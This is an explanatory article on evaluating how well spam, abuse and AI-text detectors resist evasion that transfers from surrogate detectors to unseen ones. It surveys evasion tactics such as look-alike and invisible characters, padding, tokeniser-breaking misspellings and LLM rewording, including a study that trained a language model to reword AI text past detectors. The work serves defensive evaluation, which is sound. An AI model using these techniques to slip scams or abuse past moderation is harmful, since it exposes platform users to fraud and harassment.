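# Measuring how well spam and abuse detectors withstand evasion that transfers between them

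## What spam and abuse detectors do, and what it means to evade one

Spam and abuse detectors automatically screen messages, images and accounts for material that a platform bans, such as bulk advertising, harassment, scams and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). A detector is a classifier that gives each item a score and flags the item when the score passes a threshold. Some senders alter banned material to get it past detectors, so platforms want to know in advance how well their detectors withstand these alterations. One way to find out is to develop alterations against some detectors and try them on others that were not used to develop them.

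People cannot review everything posted to a large platform before it is published. Social Media Today (2026) reported that TikTok removed around 104 million uploads in the European Union in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. *Trading nuance for scale?*, an analysis of 439 million moderation decisions by eight very large platforms, found that automated systems enforced the vast majority of them.

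### From a score to a decision

Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a model that predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system that then decides whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to human reviewers. Because the two are separate, a company can change what happens to posts without changing the model. Mark Zuckerberg announced such a change in January 2025, saying Meta would tune its filters "to require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, 2025). This amounts to raising the threshold for removal, so Meta takes down fewer legitimate posts by mistake but leaves more harmful ones up.

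Detectors report scores in different forms. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, tested two commercial services. Spam Hunter returns a number from 0 to 10, and its vendor recommends treating anything above 6 as spam. OOPSpam returns a number from 0 to 6, with a threshold of 3. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), a language model receives the policy, the content and some account details, and returns a verdict, a probability and its reasoning.

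Some items are hard even for people to classify. Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, labelled 802 of their 2,742 samples "Uncertain" because expert annotators could not decide without more information, such as the sender's address. Platforms can send such cases to staff, but they need a separate threshold for doing so. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a second model to estimate the probability that a moderating language model is right about an item. Items with estimates below a cut-off go to a human reviewer. They chose the cut-off that minimised total cost, assuming that a human review costs about 0.64 times as much as an undetected mistake. The best cut-off was consistently near 0.5.

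Cost is also why large platforms chain detectors together. *Filter-And-Refine* (2025) describes a video system in which a light model clears low-risk uploads and a larger model that costs more to run examines only the rest. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a similar arrangement inside the company, where small, fast classifiers select content for a slower reasoning model to review. A sender may need to evade only the first stage, because the stronger model never reviews content that the first stage clears.

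### The kinds of detector

The oldest spam filters still widely used in experiments are word-count models. They give each word a weight based on how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail, then combine the weights into a score that depends little on word order or meaning.

Fine-tuned language models came next. The usual example is BERT, which Google introduced in 2018. Its developers trained it on large amounts of general text, and platforms then train it further on their own labelled examples. BERT and similar models take context into account, so the same word can affect the classification differently in different sentences.

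Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, can moderate from written instructions: a developer supplies the policy and the item, and the model returns a judgment. OpenAI notes that older classifiers are not given the policy and can only approximate it from examples that people labelled under it. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that platforms have been moving from BERT-style filters to large language models. Topcuoglu and colleagues found that the best language models they tried beat a fine-tuned BERT, especially on scams unlike those in its training data. However, OpenAI has observed that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its own model that works from a written policy.

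Image classifiers do the same for pictures, including screenshots of fake login pages. Models of account behaviour score the sender rather than a single message. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes one that detects impersonators of public figures from profile details and posting patterns, and credits AI with an 80% fall in user reports of high-profile impersonation.

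### Two error rates and a threshold

Suppose that 1,000 messages arrive, 200 of them harmful and 800 legitimate. The true positive rate is the share of the harmful messages that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of the legitimate messages that it flags by mistake. Both move when the threshold moves, as this invented detector with scores between 0 and 1 shows:

| Threshold | Harmful messages flagged (of 200) | True positive rate | Legitimate messages flagged (of 800) | False positive rate |
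|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 150 | 75% | 4 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 180 | 90% | 16 | 2% |
| 0.3 | 194 | 97% | 120 | 15% |

The model is the same in all three rows, but anyone who saw only the third column would think the last detector was by far the best.

Detectors that catch similar shares of spam can differ widely in how many legitimate messages they flag. Salman and colleagues tested detectors on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate text messages. Two freely available models caught 88.8% and 89.9% of the spam, but wrongly flagged 0.52% and 13.02% of the legitimate messages, respectively. Plino, a commercial service in the same study, caught 83.4% of the spam and flagged 65% of the legitimate messages. In an evasion test that contained only spam, Plino could look robust simply because it flags most messages, including legitimate ones.

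Whether an alteration succeeds also depends on the threshold. If rewording a message lowers its score from 0.95 to 0.60, the message gets past a detector with a threshold of 0.7 but is caught by an identical detector with a threshold of 0.5. A tester therefore has to set thresholds by a common rule before comparing two detectors. A natural rule is that each detector should wrongly flag the same share of legitimate messages, say 1%.

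Outside researchers often cannot calibrate a commercial detector's threshold themselves. The commercial services that Salman and colleagues studied returned only coarse whole-number scores and limited how many requests a user could make, so the researchers kept the vendors' recommended thresholds, reasoning that customers run the services that way. This is a fair way to rate a service as sold, but a difference between two services may be partly due to the thresholds their vendors chose.

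The figures that platforms publish do not fill this gap. TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions later proved accurate, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. That number is a share of removals, which is neither of the two rates above, and it depends heavily on how much of the content was harmful. In the middle row of the table, 180 of 196 flags are right, or 92%. If only 20 of the 1,000 messages were harmful, the same detector would be right on fewer than half of its flags.

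### What counts as evasion

Evasion means altering harmful content so that a detector passes it but it still has its intended effect on the reader. If a scammer deletes the link, the phone number and the request for money, the message will get past most filters, but this doesn't count as evasion because the message will no longer defraud anyone.

Careful tests check that an altered message can still serve its harmful purpose. When Salman and colleagues altered words in spam, they left web links, email addresses and phone numbers unchanged so that a victim could still respond. They also checked that changes to a message's encoding survived real delivery between phones, and dropped one class, which used hidden characters to reverse the order of the displayed text, because the sending app corrupted it. Jian and colleagues count a rewrite as a success only if the moderator passes it and the harmful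 intent stays recognisable. In their benchmark, a language model judges whether the intent is recognisable. When people checked a sample of the rewrites that had passed moderation, they agreed with 83.8% of the ones the model had counted as still harmful. Most disagreements overall were cases where the model missed harm that people could see, so Jian and colleagues treat their success rates as a lower bound.

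NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces attacks on spam filters to 2004, when two groups of researchers showed that small changes could fool the simple linear models then in use. A popular early method was padding, which meant adding words typical of legitimate mail to lower a message's score in a word-count filter. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, report that Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek got around half of the blocked spam past a filter by adding a fairly small number of words.

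Later work uses a wider range of alterations. Spelling changes add, drop or swap letters inside a word. Spacing changes split words or run them together, which disrupts how a detector divides text into units. Look-alike characters look the same to a reader as the letters they replace, but a computer stores them under different codes. Invisible characters change the stored text without changing its appearance.

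Other classes of evasion change the language itself. Word substitution replaces a word likely to trigger the detector with one of similar meaning. Rewording changes a sentence or a whole message, sometimes using metaphor or a community's private slang, and AI systems can now do this. Language mixing combines two or more languages in one message, and *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection* (2026) lists it among the tactics of text-message scammers. Senders commonly crop, mask or blur pictures. To evade a model of account behaviour, the sender has to change the profile or the pattern of posting, and may not be able to change everything the model uses.

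### Three attackers

How hard evasion is depends on what the attacker knows, and the research literature separates three cases.

In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the detector's design, parameters and training data, and can calculate which change will lower the score most. The main reason for studying this setting, given by NIST, is that it tests a system against the worst case. But Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) point out in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* that most security detectors are proprietary, so white-box results may not reflect what a real adversary can do.

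Another attacker can only query the detector and see its responses. A response may be just a verdict, or it may include a score that shows whether a change helped. NIST notes that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The main protocol in *EvoHarmBench* simulates this attacker by having a language model rewrite a text, receive the moderator's response and revise again.

The remaining attacker develops the alteration on a surrogate, a detector the attacker can query or inspect, and has no contact with the target until sending it the finished message, hoping the alteration will work there too. If the alteration also evades the target, it has transferred. A held-out detector is one that plays no part in developing the alteration and that a tester uses only for scoring.

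Researchers also use the word "transfer" more loosely. In some of the studies that NIST reviews, they trained the surrogate on answers collected from the target itself. An attacker who does this has queried the target, so the target no longer counts as held out. In other studies, researchers trained several surrogates without any contact with the target, which matches the third attacker.

A surrogate can also resemble its target too closely for the test to be informative. Suciu and colleagues list four ways an attacker may be limited: the attacker may not fully know the detector's features, its learning algorithm or its training examples, and may not be able to change all the features that matter. Most earlier work had varied one of these limits at a time, usually knowledge of the algorithm. When Suciu and colleagues varied more of them, an existing evasion attack was less effective than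 it was thought to be. So an experiment whose surrogate and held-out detectors share training data and differ only in design probably makes transfer look easier than it would be for a sender outside a platform.

### Why platforms should care about the third attacker

A platform keeps its detectors private and can limit how often anyone tries them. Each failed attempt on a live service is also flagged, and the platform can suspend the account that sent it. These measures do little against someone who does the trial and error on another detector, because the platform has nothing to log until the finished message arrives. Suciu and colleagues write that transferability "renders secrecy ineffective".

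Some evidence suggests that ordinary criminals use simple methods to evade detectors. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that sent uncertain cases to security analysts. Among 4,600 of these cases, the researchers found 100 pages that someone had altered to evade detection, using simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of mathematical optimisation. A laboratory test with a well-built surrogate may therefore simulate a more skilled sender than the typical one. However, the sample included only pages the detector was unsure about, so it missed the best evasions, which would be among the pages the detector confidently judged legitimate.

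The EU's Digital Services Act requires services to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, and the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* dates the first reports in a common format to February 2026. These figures also miss successful evasions that nobody reports, because they leave no trace in a platform's records. The 5,002 texts behind *EvoHarmBench* became available to researchers because users reported them after they had got past moderation.

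To measure resistance to transferred evasion directly, evaluators have to create the evasions themselves. They alter known harmful items to get past surrogate detectors, then count how many get past held-out ones. The counts vary between held-out detectors and depend on the thresholds, the surrogates and who decides whether an altered message still works. The remaining problem is how to turn these counts into a number that a platform can use to judge how well its detector would resist a sender who has never interacted with it.

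## How evasion is scored across detectors the attacker never used

To score evasion, a tester divides detectors into surrogates and held-out detectors, and uses legitimate items to set each detector's threshold. The tester then develops an alteration using only the surrogates, checks that the altered items keep their meaning, counts how many get past each held-out detector, and averages the results. A mistake at any of these steps can change the final percentage in a way that readers can't detect from the percentage alone.

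Ranganath and Ramesh (2026) published enough detail in *StealthRL* to follow a score from beginning to end. They trained a language model to reword AI-written text so that detectors would classify it as human. The scoring works the same way as for spam filters, with AI-written texts in place of harmful items and human-written texts in place of legitimate ones. Averaged over four detectors, 97.6% of the reworded texts passed, but 55.0% of the texts had passed before the model reworded them, so the 97.6% figure overstates the strength of the attack.

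### Choosing the held-out detectors

Two detectors guided the training. One is a RoBERTa classifier that OpenAI trained on output from GPT-2, an early language model. The other, Fast-DetectGPT, scores a text by comparing its wording with what a language model would predict. Ranganath and Ramesh kept two other detectors out of training. Binoculars compares the predictions of two language models, and the MAGE detector is a classifier that comes with the MAGE benchmark, the collection of human and AI texts they used throughout.

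MAGE is the study's only fully held-out detector, used neither to train the rewriter nor to choose among its versions. Before the final test, Ranganath and Ramesh compared a few versions of their rewriter on a smaller set of 1,000 human and 1,000 AI texts, measuring evasion as the average over RoBERTa, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars. Binoculars was not used in training, but its scores therefore helped determine which version went forward. The effect is probably small, since choosing among a few versions passes on much less information about a detector than training against it does.

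A tester who wants to pick the best version of an attack needs a third group of detectors, separate from those used to build the attack and those used to score it. *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) does this for image classifiers. The researchers built altered images on one group of surrogate models and set aside eight others, seven for validation and one as the target. They tried the images that fooled at least five of the seven on the target, and repeated the process until each of the eight had been the target once. Images that passed validation were significantly more likely to fool the target. Selection therefore makes an attack stronger, but it inflates the score if the tester selects on the same detectors used for scoring.

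Some held-out detectors also closely resemble a surrogate. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) trained 24 image classifiers for each of three tasks, varying the source of the images, the balance of the classes and the architecture. Attacks transferred much better between classifiers with the same architecture, and often barely worked between different ones. The four detectors in the rewording study work on different principles, so its test is fairly demanding. However, the rewriter's training texts, the test texts and the MAGE detector all come from the same benchmark, so the results may not carry over to other kinds of writing.

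The version of a detector the tester runs also matters. Ranganath and Ramesh ran Binoculars with two small GPT-2 models, and it caught 36.7% of unaltered AI texts at a 1% false positive rate. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, ran it with a larger pair of models on different texts, and it caught 74%. Some of that gap may come from the texts, but an evasion score for the small version is weak evidence about the larger one.

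### Setting thresholds on legitimate items

Ranganath and Ramesh set each detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores on 15,310 human-written texts, so that the detector wrongly flags 1% of them. A fair comparison needs the same rule for all four detectors.

The rewording study's weak point is that it set its thresholds and measured its false positive rate on the same 15,310 texts, which guarantees the 1% rate. Shill and Nandi set their thresholds on half of their human texts and checked them on the other half. The detectors flagged 1.1% of the unseen human texts in one collection and 0.9% in the other, close to the 1% target.

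Setting a threshold also requires enough legitimate items. *IdeaLens* (2026) set one only when there were enough to expect at least 25 false positives at the target rate, which means 2,500 items for a 1% false-positive rate and 25,000 for a 0.1% rate. It also kept these items separate from the ones used to choose between versions of its model.

A threshold that is right for one kind of text can be badly wrong for another. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) reports that when eight detectors used thresholds set for a 5% false positive rate on one benchmark, their actual rates on another ranged from 3.87% to 30.20%. A difference in text length alone can cause errors this large. In *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026), Binoculars flagged 29% of human texts that were 10 tokens (words or parts of words) long when its threshold was set on texts of 200 tokens. Many spam messages are about that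 short, so a platform that sets thresholds on emails or articles and then tests on text messages will get a meaningless evasion rate.

The threshold must stay fixed once it is set. Some testers choose a new one after each alteration, and others report only AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. AUROC doesn't use a threshold, and it can rise even when a detector catches fewer AI texts at a fixed one. When Shill and Nandi paraphrased AI texts, AUROC rose for five of the nine detectors they tested, but all nine caught fewer texts at the fixed threshold. For Binoculars, AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.935 while the share of AI texts caught fell from 74% to 68%.

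Shill and Nandi also altered the human texts, which most testers leave unchanged. After invisible characters were inserted, one simple detector flagged 98% of human texts at a threshold meant to flag 1%. In a test that altered only the AI texts, the attack appeared to improve the same detector. Legitimate messages also pick up stray characters, for instance through copying and formatting, so a spam filter that resists this attack by flagging every message with such characters may be of little use.

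An evasion score is hard to interpret without its false positive rate, because the choice of rate can change the score substantially. Raising the rate from 1% to 5% lowered the share of reworded texts that the MAGE detector passed from 91.1% to 72.8%, and the four-detector mean from 97.6% to 92.4%.

### Developing the alteration on surrogates only

During training, the rewriter received a reward for lowering the scores of RoBERTa and Fast-DetectGPT. In the final test, it reworded each text once without querying any detector. Ranganath and Ramesh compared the rewriter with other methods and listed how many detector queries each one makes. One of them writes four versions of every text and uses RoBERTa's scores to choose among them, so it gets detector feedback during the attack, which the trained rewriter does not.

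Such differences in access can reverse a comparison. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues reviewed 164 attacks on image classifiers. They re-examined a newer attack that used surrogates and needed fewer queries than an older attack that used none. They then gave the older attack the same surrogates by trying transferred images first and querying the target only for those that failed. With this change, the older attack needed 117 queries on average, while the newer attack needed 1,242. They recommend comparing attacks only when the attackers have the same access.

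Knowing when to stop an attack is also difficult. In the experiments by Suya and colleagues, altered images fooled the surrogates almost every time early in the attack, while success on the target kept rising for much longer. One attack's success rate on the target rose from under 20% to nearly 80%. On another target, which was trained to resist attacks, success peaked after about ten rounds. Nothing they measured on the surrogates reliably indicated the best moment to stop.

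The tester has to fix the stopping rule beforehand or choose it on separate validation detectors. Reporting the round with the highest success rate on the held-out detector would rely on information that a sender without access to that detector wouldn't have.

### Checking that the meaning survives

Ranganath and Ramesh checked in several ways that the reworded texts still meant the same as the originals. All the reworded texts passed a basic filter, which required at least ten words and no more than three times the length of the original. They also measured similarity with E5, a model that turns each text into a list of numbers for comparison. Identical texts score 1, and the reworded texts averaged 0.901.

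That is less reassuring than it looks because E5 similarity was also part of the training reward, though with a much smaller weight than evasion. A rewriter can learn to score well on the measure it is rewarded for without preserving meaning, so the tester needs a measure that was not used in training.

To check whether rewording preserved meaning, the researchers used a separate model to estimate the probability that the original text implies the reworded one, and the reverse, and kept the lower number. On this entailment measure, plain paraphrases averaged 0.967 and the trained rewriter's texts averaged 0.316. A language model also rated similarity of meaning from 1 to 5, and the averages were 4.06 for the plain paraphrases and 2.64 for the rewriter's texts. Some of the texts that evaded detection may therefore no longer mean the same thing as the originals.

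The 97.6% counts every text that passed the detectors, including those. Ranganath and Ramesh give only the average entailment score, 0.316, so readers can't recompute the exact success rate without those texts. But if more than 63.2% of the texts had scored at least 0.5, the average would be above 0.316. So if success also required a score of at least 0.5, the success rate could not exceed about 63% on any detector, and it might be far lower.

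This result comes from one automatic measure, the entailment score, which a single changed detail can lower even when a long text otherwise keeps its meaning. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because plain paraphrases of the same texts scored 0.967. Ranganath and Ramesh describe their method as a stress test, not a paraphraser of equal quality.

Automatic measures can also find a change of meaning where a reader would see none. An attack in the same study used only look-alike characters, yet its average entailment score was 0.847 and the language-model judge rated similarity at 2.92 out of 5. It makes more sense to judge character changes by comparing how the text looks on screen, but there is still no good substitute for asking people whether rewording has changed the meaning.

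Rewritten spam needs a stricter check than general similarity, because it can keep the original's topic but lose the harmful part. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, tested two automated ways of rewriting spam and abusive messages, with a language model checking similarity. On text-message spam, with Llama-3-70B as both detector and checker, the simpler method succeeded 74.0% of the time and the more elaborate one 63.5%. The researchers read the results and found that many of the simpler method's messages were much shorter than the originals and contained only fragments of them, yet Llama had rated them as very similar. Much of the simpler method's lead may therefore be due to a lenient checker.

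They also found that rewritten spam often had placeholders where links, phone numbers and email addresses had been. As they point out, a real sender could put these details back, but the detector would then receive a different message, and a link is the kind of detail that might get it flagged. The tester should restore the details before scoring the message.

The score can include the meaning check in two ways. Suppose that 100 altered messages reach a detector, 60 of them keep their meaning, and 54 of those 60 get past it. Dividing 54 by all 100 gives 54%, which is how often the attack works. Dividing by the 60 gives 90%, which is how often the detector misses an altered message that keeps its meaning. Both figures are useful but easy to confuse. Jian and colleagues divide by all altered messages.

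The score should also be reported with how much the attacker changed the input. Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, argue that success rate alone is not a sound measure of transfer, and they make the amount of distortion central to their evaluation of image attacks. A rough equivalent for text would be to report success at a stated minimum level of preserved meaning.

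### Raw and conditional rates

The next step is to count. For a single detector, three rates matter:

- Clean miss rate, *m* = unaltered harmful items the detector passes ÷ all harmful items
- Raw evasion rate, *r* = altered harmful items the detector passes ÷ all altered harmful items
- Conditional evasion rate, *c* = items caught before alteration and passed afterwards ÷ items caught before alteration

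The raw rate measures how much gets through, while the conditional rate measures the effect of the alteration. Computing the conditional rate requires the detector's result for each item before and after it was altered. Many studies publish only *m* and *r*, but these are enough to calculate a minimum for the conditional rate.

Take 100 items, and suppose that the detector misses 40 of them unaltered and 70 altered. At most 40 of the 70 can be items it would have missed anyway. So at least 30 must be items that it used to catch, and it used to catch 60, which makes the conditional rate at least 30 ÷ 60, or 50%. In general:

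*c* ≥ (*r* − *m*) ÷ (1 − *m*)

The true rate can be higher because altering a message sometimes gets it caught when it would otherwise have passed. If that happened to ten of the 40 in the example, 40 of the 70 passes would come from messages caught without the alteration, and the conditional rate would be 67%.

The held-out MAGE detector has a clean miss rate of 0.157 and a raw rate of 0.911, so the minimum is (0.911 − 0.157) ÷ (1 − 0.157), or about 0.89. The table gives the minimums for all four detectors, calculated the same way from the published rates, for both the trained rewriter and plain paraphrasing by a language model without detector feedback. All rates are at 1% false positives.

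| Detector | Part in the attack | Clean miss rate | Rewriter: raw rate | Rewriter: conditional rate, at least | Plain paraphrase: raw rate | Plain paraphrase: conditional rate, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Training | 79.7% | 99.8% | 99.0% | 88.9% | 45.3% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Training | 61.2% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 85.2% | 61.9% |
| Binoculars | Version selection | 63.3% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 84.2% | 56.9% |
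| MAGE | None | 15.7% | 91.1% | 89.4% | 28.0% | 14.6% |
| Mean of four | | 55.0% | 97.6% | 96.8% | 71.6% | 44.7% |

The correction makes little difference for the trained rewriter, because the rewriter got almost everything past the detectors, including nearly all the texts they had caught before. It matters much more for plain paraphrasing, where the raw rate of 71.6% overstates the attack because 55.0% of the texts would have passed unchanged.

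For plain paraphrasing, the MAGE detector's true conditional rate lies between the minimum of 14.6% and 33.2%. The upper figure, 0.280 ÷ 0.843, assumes that every paraphrase that passed came from a text the detector originally caught. For Binoculars the range is 56.9% to 100%. The more texts a detector misses before they are altered, the less a reader can learn about the alteration from the published rates, and the more they need the results for individual items.

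The formula has to be applied to each detector separately before the results are averaged. For the trained rewriter, the average of the four separate minimums is 96.8%, but putting the four-detector means straight into the formula gives 94.7%. Using the means gives more weight to detectors that caught more initially, including the MAGE detector, which held up best.

Each detector's conditional rate is also calculated from a different set of items. RoBERTa caught only about 3,000 of the 14,656 unaltered AI texts, while the MAGE detector caught about 12,400, so RoBERTa's conditional rate describes its performance on a small and probably easy group. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) avoids this problem by using only items that every surrogate and target classified correctly before the attack. This tests all the systems on the same items but excludes the hard ones.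 For the four detectors in the table, a common set could contain at most 20.3% of the texts, the share that RoBERTa caught.

Sultana and colleagues used another denominator. They began with text-message spam that GPT-4o, their surrogate, had classified correctly, and their rewriting got 51.5% of it past GPT-4o. They tested only those successes on a held-out classifier, and 86.3% got past it, so about 44% of the original messages evaded both. The 86.3% rate applies to a sender who discards whatever fails on the surrogate, while the 44% measures how much of a given stock of spam can be made to work. Neither is directly comparable with the rates in the table, which count every text whether or not it beat the surrogates.

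### Averaging over targets and over surrogates

The panel mean is the sum of the detectors' evasion rates divided by the number of detectors:

Panel mean = (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₖ) ÷ *k*

In the rewording study, *k* is 4, but two of the four detectors guided the training, so their results reflect how well the rewriter learned its task and give no evidence of transfer. The mean for Binoculars and MAGE, which played no part in training, is about 95.5%, with a clean miss rate of 39.5% and a conditional rate of at least 94.4%. Excluding Binoculars leaves only MAGE's 91.1%. The attack still transferred strongly by this count, which includes texts whose meaning changed.

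Ranganath and Ramesh repeated the rewording twice with different random choices, and the four-detector mean changed by only about 0.1 percentage points. The score is therefore stable for these detectors, but it could change a lot with different ones, since the two detectors in the held-out mean differ by almost nine points.

That study has a single set of surrogates. When a tester develops the alteration separately on several surrogates, the results form a table with a row for each surrogate and a column for each target. These numbers are invented:

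| Surrogate | Target X | Target Y | Target Z | Mean over targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 10% | 50% |
| B | 70% | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| C | 30% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Mean over surrogates | 60% | 50% | 20% | 43% |

The mean over targets measures how well evasion practised on a given surrogate transfers. A sender who doesn't know which detector a platform uses would do better to practise on A or B than on C. A platform needs the mean over surrogates, which measures how well its own detector resists evasion when it can't know what senders practise on. Z resists best by this measure. The 43% in the corner averages over both surrogates and targets, so adding another surrogate like C would lower it without making any target safer.

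In some studies the same models serve as both surrogates and targets. Alecci and colleagues crossed their 24 classifiers with each other, which gives 576 pairs per task. In 24 of those pairs the surrogate and the target are the same model, so they don't measure transfer. They make up only 4% of the pairs here, but with three models they would make up a third, and including them could raise the average considerably.

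A cell can itself be an average. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compares image classifiers trained in different ways, and each cell of its main table averages the results for 32 pairs, made from 4 surrogates and 8 targets. This is a reasonable way to compare training methods, but readers can't recover the result for any one target.

Averaging over surrogates also assumes that the attacker is equally likely to use any of them. Maho and colleagues found that an attacker who picks a surrogate at random may do far worse than one who attacks the target by querying it. They propose using a few queries to the target to choose the surrogate. This works well for the attacker, but the target is then no longer held out.

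## Why a message that evades one detector often evades another

Detectors that learn to catch the same spam tend to react to the same features of a message, so a change that lowers one detector's score often lowers another's. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019) worked out how much of an attack's effect carries over from one model to another. Their attacker never queries the target model and instead trains a surrogate to stand in for it, using separate examples of the same kind.

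### The effect of a small change

In the theory, success is measured by the target's loss, which is how wrong the detector is about an item. For a harmful message, the loss rises as the score falls. The gradient of the loss shows how fast the loss changes when each feature of the message changes slightly. Drawn as an arrow, the gradient points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and its length shows how steep the rise is.

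Suppose the attacker can change a message by a total distance of at most ε. To do the most damage to the surrogate, the attacker moves the message a distance ε along the surrogate's gradient. If ε is small, the target's loss follows nearly a straight line over that distance, and it rises by about

ε × ‖*g*‖ × cos θ

where ‖*g*‖ is the length of the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the target's gradient and the surrogate's.

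The attacker chooses ε, but the message still has to work on its reader, which limits how large the change can be. The length of the target's gradient measures how sensitive the target is to changes, and it does not depend on the attacker's surrogate. The cosine measures how similarly the two detectors respond to the same changes. It equals the attack's effect on the target as a fraction of the effect of a white-box attack, which is developed on the target itself. When the cosine is 1, the gradients point the same way and the two attacks are equally effective. When it is 0, the attack has no effect on the target, and when it is negative, the attack raises the target's spam score.

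Comparing gradient lengths between models is risky, because doubling every weight and the threshold in a simple filter doubles the gradient without changing any decision. Demontis and colleagues compare lengths only between models trained with the same learning algorithm.

They also measure the variability of the surrogate's loss, which does not appear in the formula. They train the surrogate several times on different samples from the same source and record how much its loss at a given point varies. If the loss varies a lot, the surrogate's gradient partly reflects the particular sample it was trained on, and an attacker who follows that gradient may exploit a quirk that the target does not have.

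### An example with two words

In a linear word-count filter, the score is the sum of each word's amount times its weight. Suppose the target gives one word a weight of 3 and another a weight of 4, and the attacker can change the two amounts by a total distance of 0.5. Real messages don't contain fractions of a word, but fractions keep the arithmetic simple. The target's gradient has length √(3² + 4²) = 5.

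| Where the attacker develops the change | Weights | Change in the two words | Cosine with target | Fall in target's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the target itself | (3, 4) | (−0.3, −0.4) | 1.00 | 2.5 |
| On surrogate A | (4, 3) | (−0.4, −0.3) | 0.96 | 2.4 |
| On surrogate B | (5, 0) | (−0.5, 0) | 0.60 | 1.5 |

A message that scores 2.0 above the target's threshold evades the target if the attacker practised on surrogate A. The target still catches it if the attacker practised on surrogate B, because B ignores the second word, which the target weighs most heavily. The attacker can't predict this difference, because each alteration lowers its own surrogate's score by 2.5. The formula is exact for linear filters because their gradient is the same everywhere.

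### What the experiments confirmed

Demontis and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten 8s and 9s and on Android apps, some of them malware. They trained several kinds of classifier, from linear models to neural networks, each in a simple version that was kept smooth during training and a complex version that could fit its examples closely. For the digits, they trained the surrogates on one set of 5,900 images and the targets on another.

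Alignment, measured by the cosine, predicted transfer well. For each pair of classifiers, transfer was measured as the target's error rate under the transferred attack divided by its error rate under an attack developed on the target itself. The correlation between this ratio and the cosine was 0.91 for digits and 0.69 for malware.

Attacks developed on simple surrogates also transferred better, as expected from the argument about variability. When the researchers altered digits to fool the complex version of one linear classifier, the targets misclassified 22% of them on average. With the simple version, they misclassified 69%, or 64% when the surrogate had only a fifth of the training data. However, fooling a simple surrogate takes a larger alteration, which in spam would be more likely to spoil the message. Simple versions were also harder to fool as targets than complex versions of the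 same classifier.

The experiments also included random forests, which combine many decision trees and have no gradient, so the theory does not cover them. For most of the other models, the forests still misclassified about half of the digits slightly altered to fool that model, no better than guessing between two classes. Demontis and colleagues found that some trees based their decision on a tiny difference in one pixel, and an attack that changes nearly every pixel is very likely to change that decision. In the malware test, the attacker could add at most 30 of 5,000 features, and the forests missed no more than 15% of the altered apps.

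### Where the theory stops

An app either has a feature or lacks it, so the malware attacker could not take the small steps that the formula assumes. This may partly explain the weaker correlation there. Text has the same problem, because a sender can replace a word or leave it alone but can't change it by a tiny amount. *SEP-Attack* (2026) notes that most transfer attacks come from research on images and do not apply directly to text, because text is discrete and models divide it up differently.

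The formula also requires both detectors to take the same input features, as word-count filters with a common vocabulary do. If two language models divide text differently, their input features differ and the angle between their gradients is undefined.

The theory fits rewording by a language model even less well, because the model follows no gradient and can replace whole sentences at once. The reworded message may be so far from the original that the target's gradient at the original doesn't predict the final score.

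Other work relaxes some of these conditions. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* measures alignment between image defences that have no usable gradient by comparing maps of what each one is sensitive to. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) proves a limit, based on how differently a collection of surrogates and a collection of targets respond to altered inputs, on how much an attack can weaken when it moves from the surrogates to the targets. If the two collections respond alike, an attack that works on the surrogates will also work on the targets, but if they don't, the proof doesn't establish whether it will.

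*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) distinguishes between changing the input that every model receives and changing one model's internal representation of it. In its experiments, attacks on the internal representations of image classifiers worked as well as ordinary attacks against the classifier they were built for, but failed to transfer to others. Such attacks can transfer only if the models' internal representations are similar enough. A spammer has no access to a platform's internal representations and has to alter the message itself, which is the kind of change that can transfer.

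### Explanations for text

Researchers have offered three explanations for why evasion transfers between text detectors: the detectors divide text in the same way, they were trained on the same data, or they both fail to capture what a message means.

A tokeniser splits a message into tokens before a language model processes it. If two detectors use the same tokeniser, a spelling change that breaks up a telltale word for one also breaks it up for the other. In *The TokenBreak Attack*, Evans, Schulz and Yeung (2025) found a class of spelling change that got past classifiers using two common tokenisation methods, BPE and WordPiece, but not those using another, Unigram. But the tokeniser usually comes with the model family, so something else about the families could explain the difference. *TokSuite* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing 14 language models that are identical except for their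 tokenisers, and found that the choice of tokeniser directly affected robustness. Its tests used natural variations in spelling and formatting, so they support the mechanism but don't measure how much evasion it allows.

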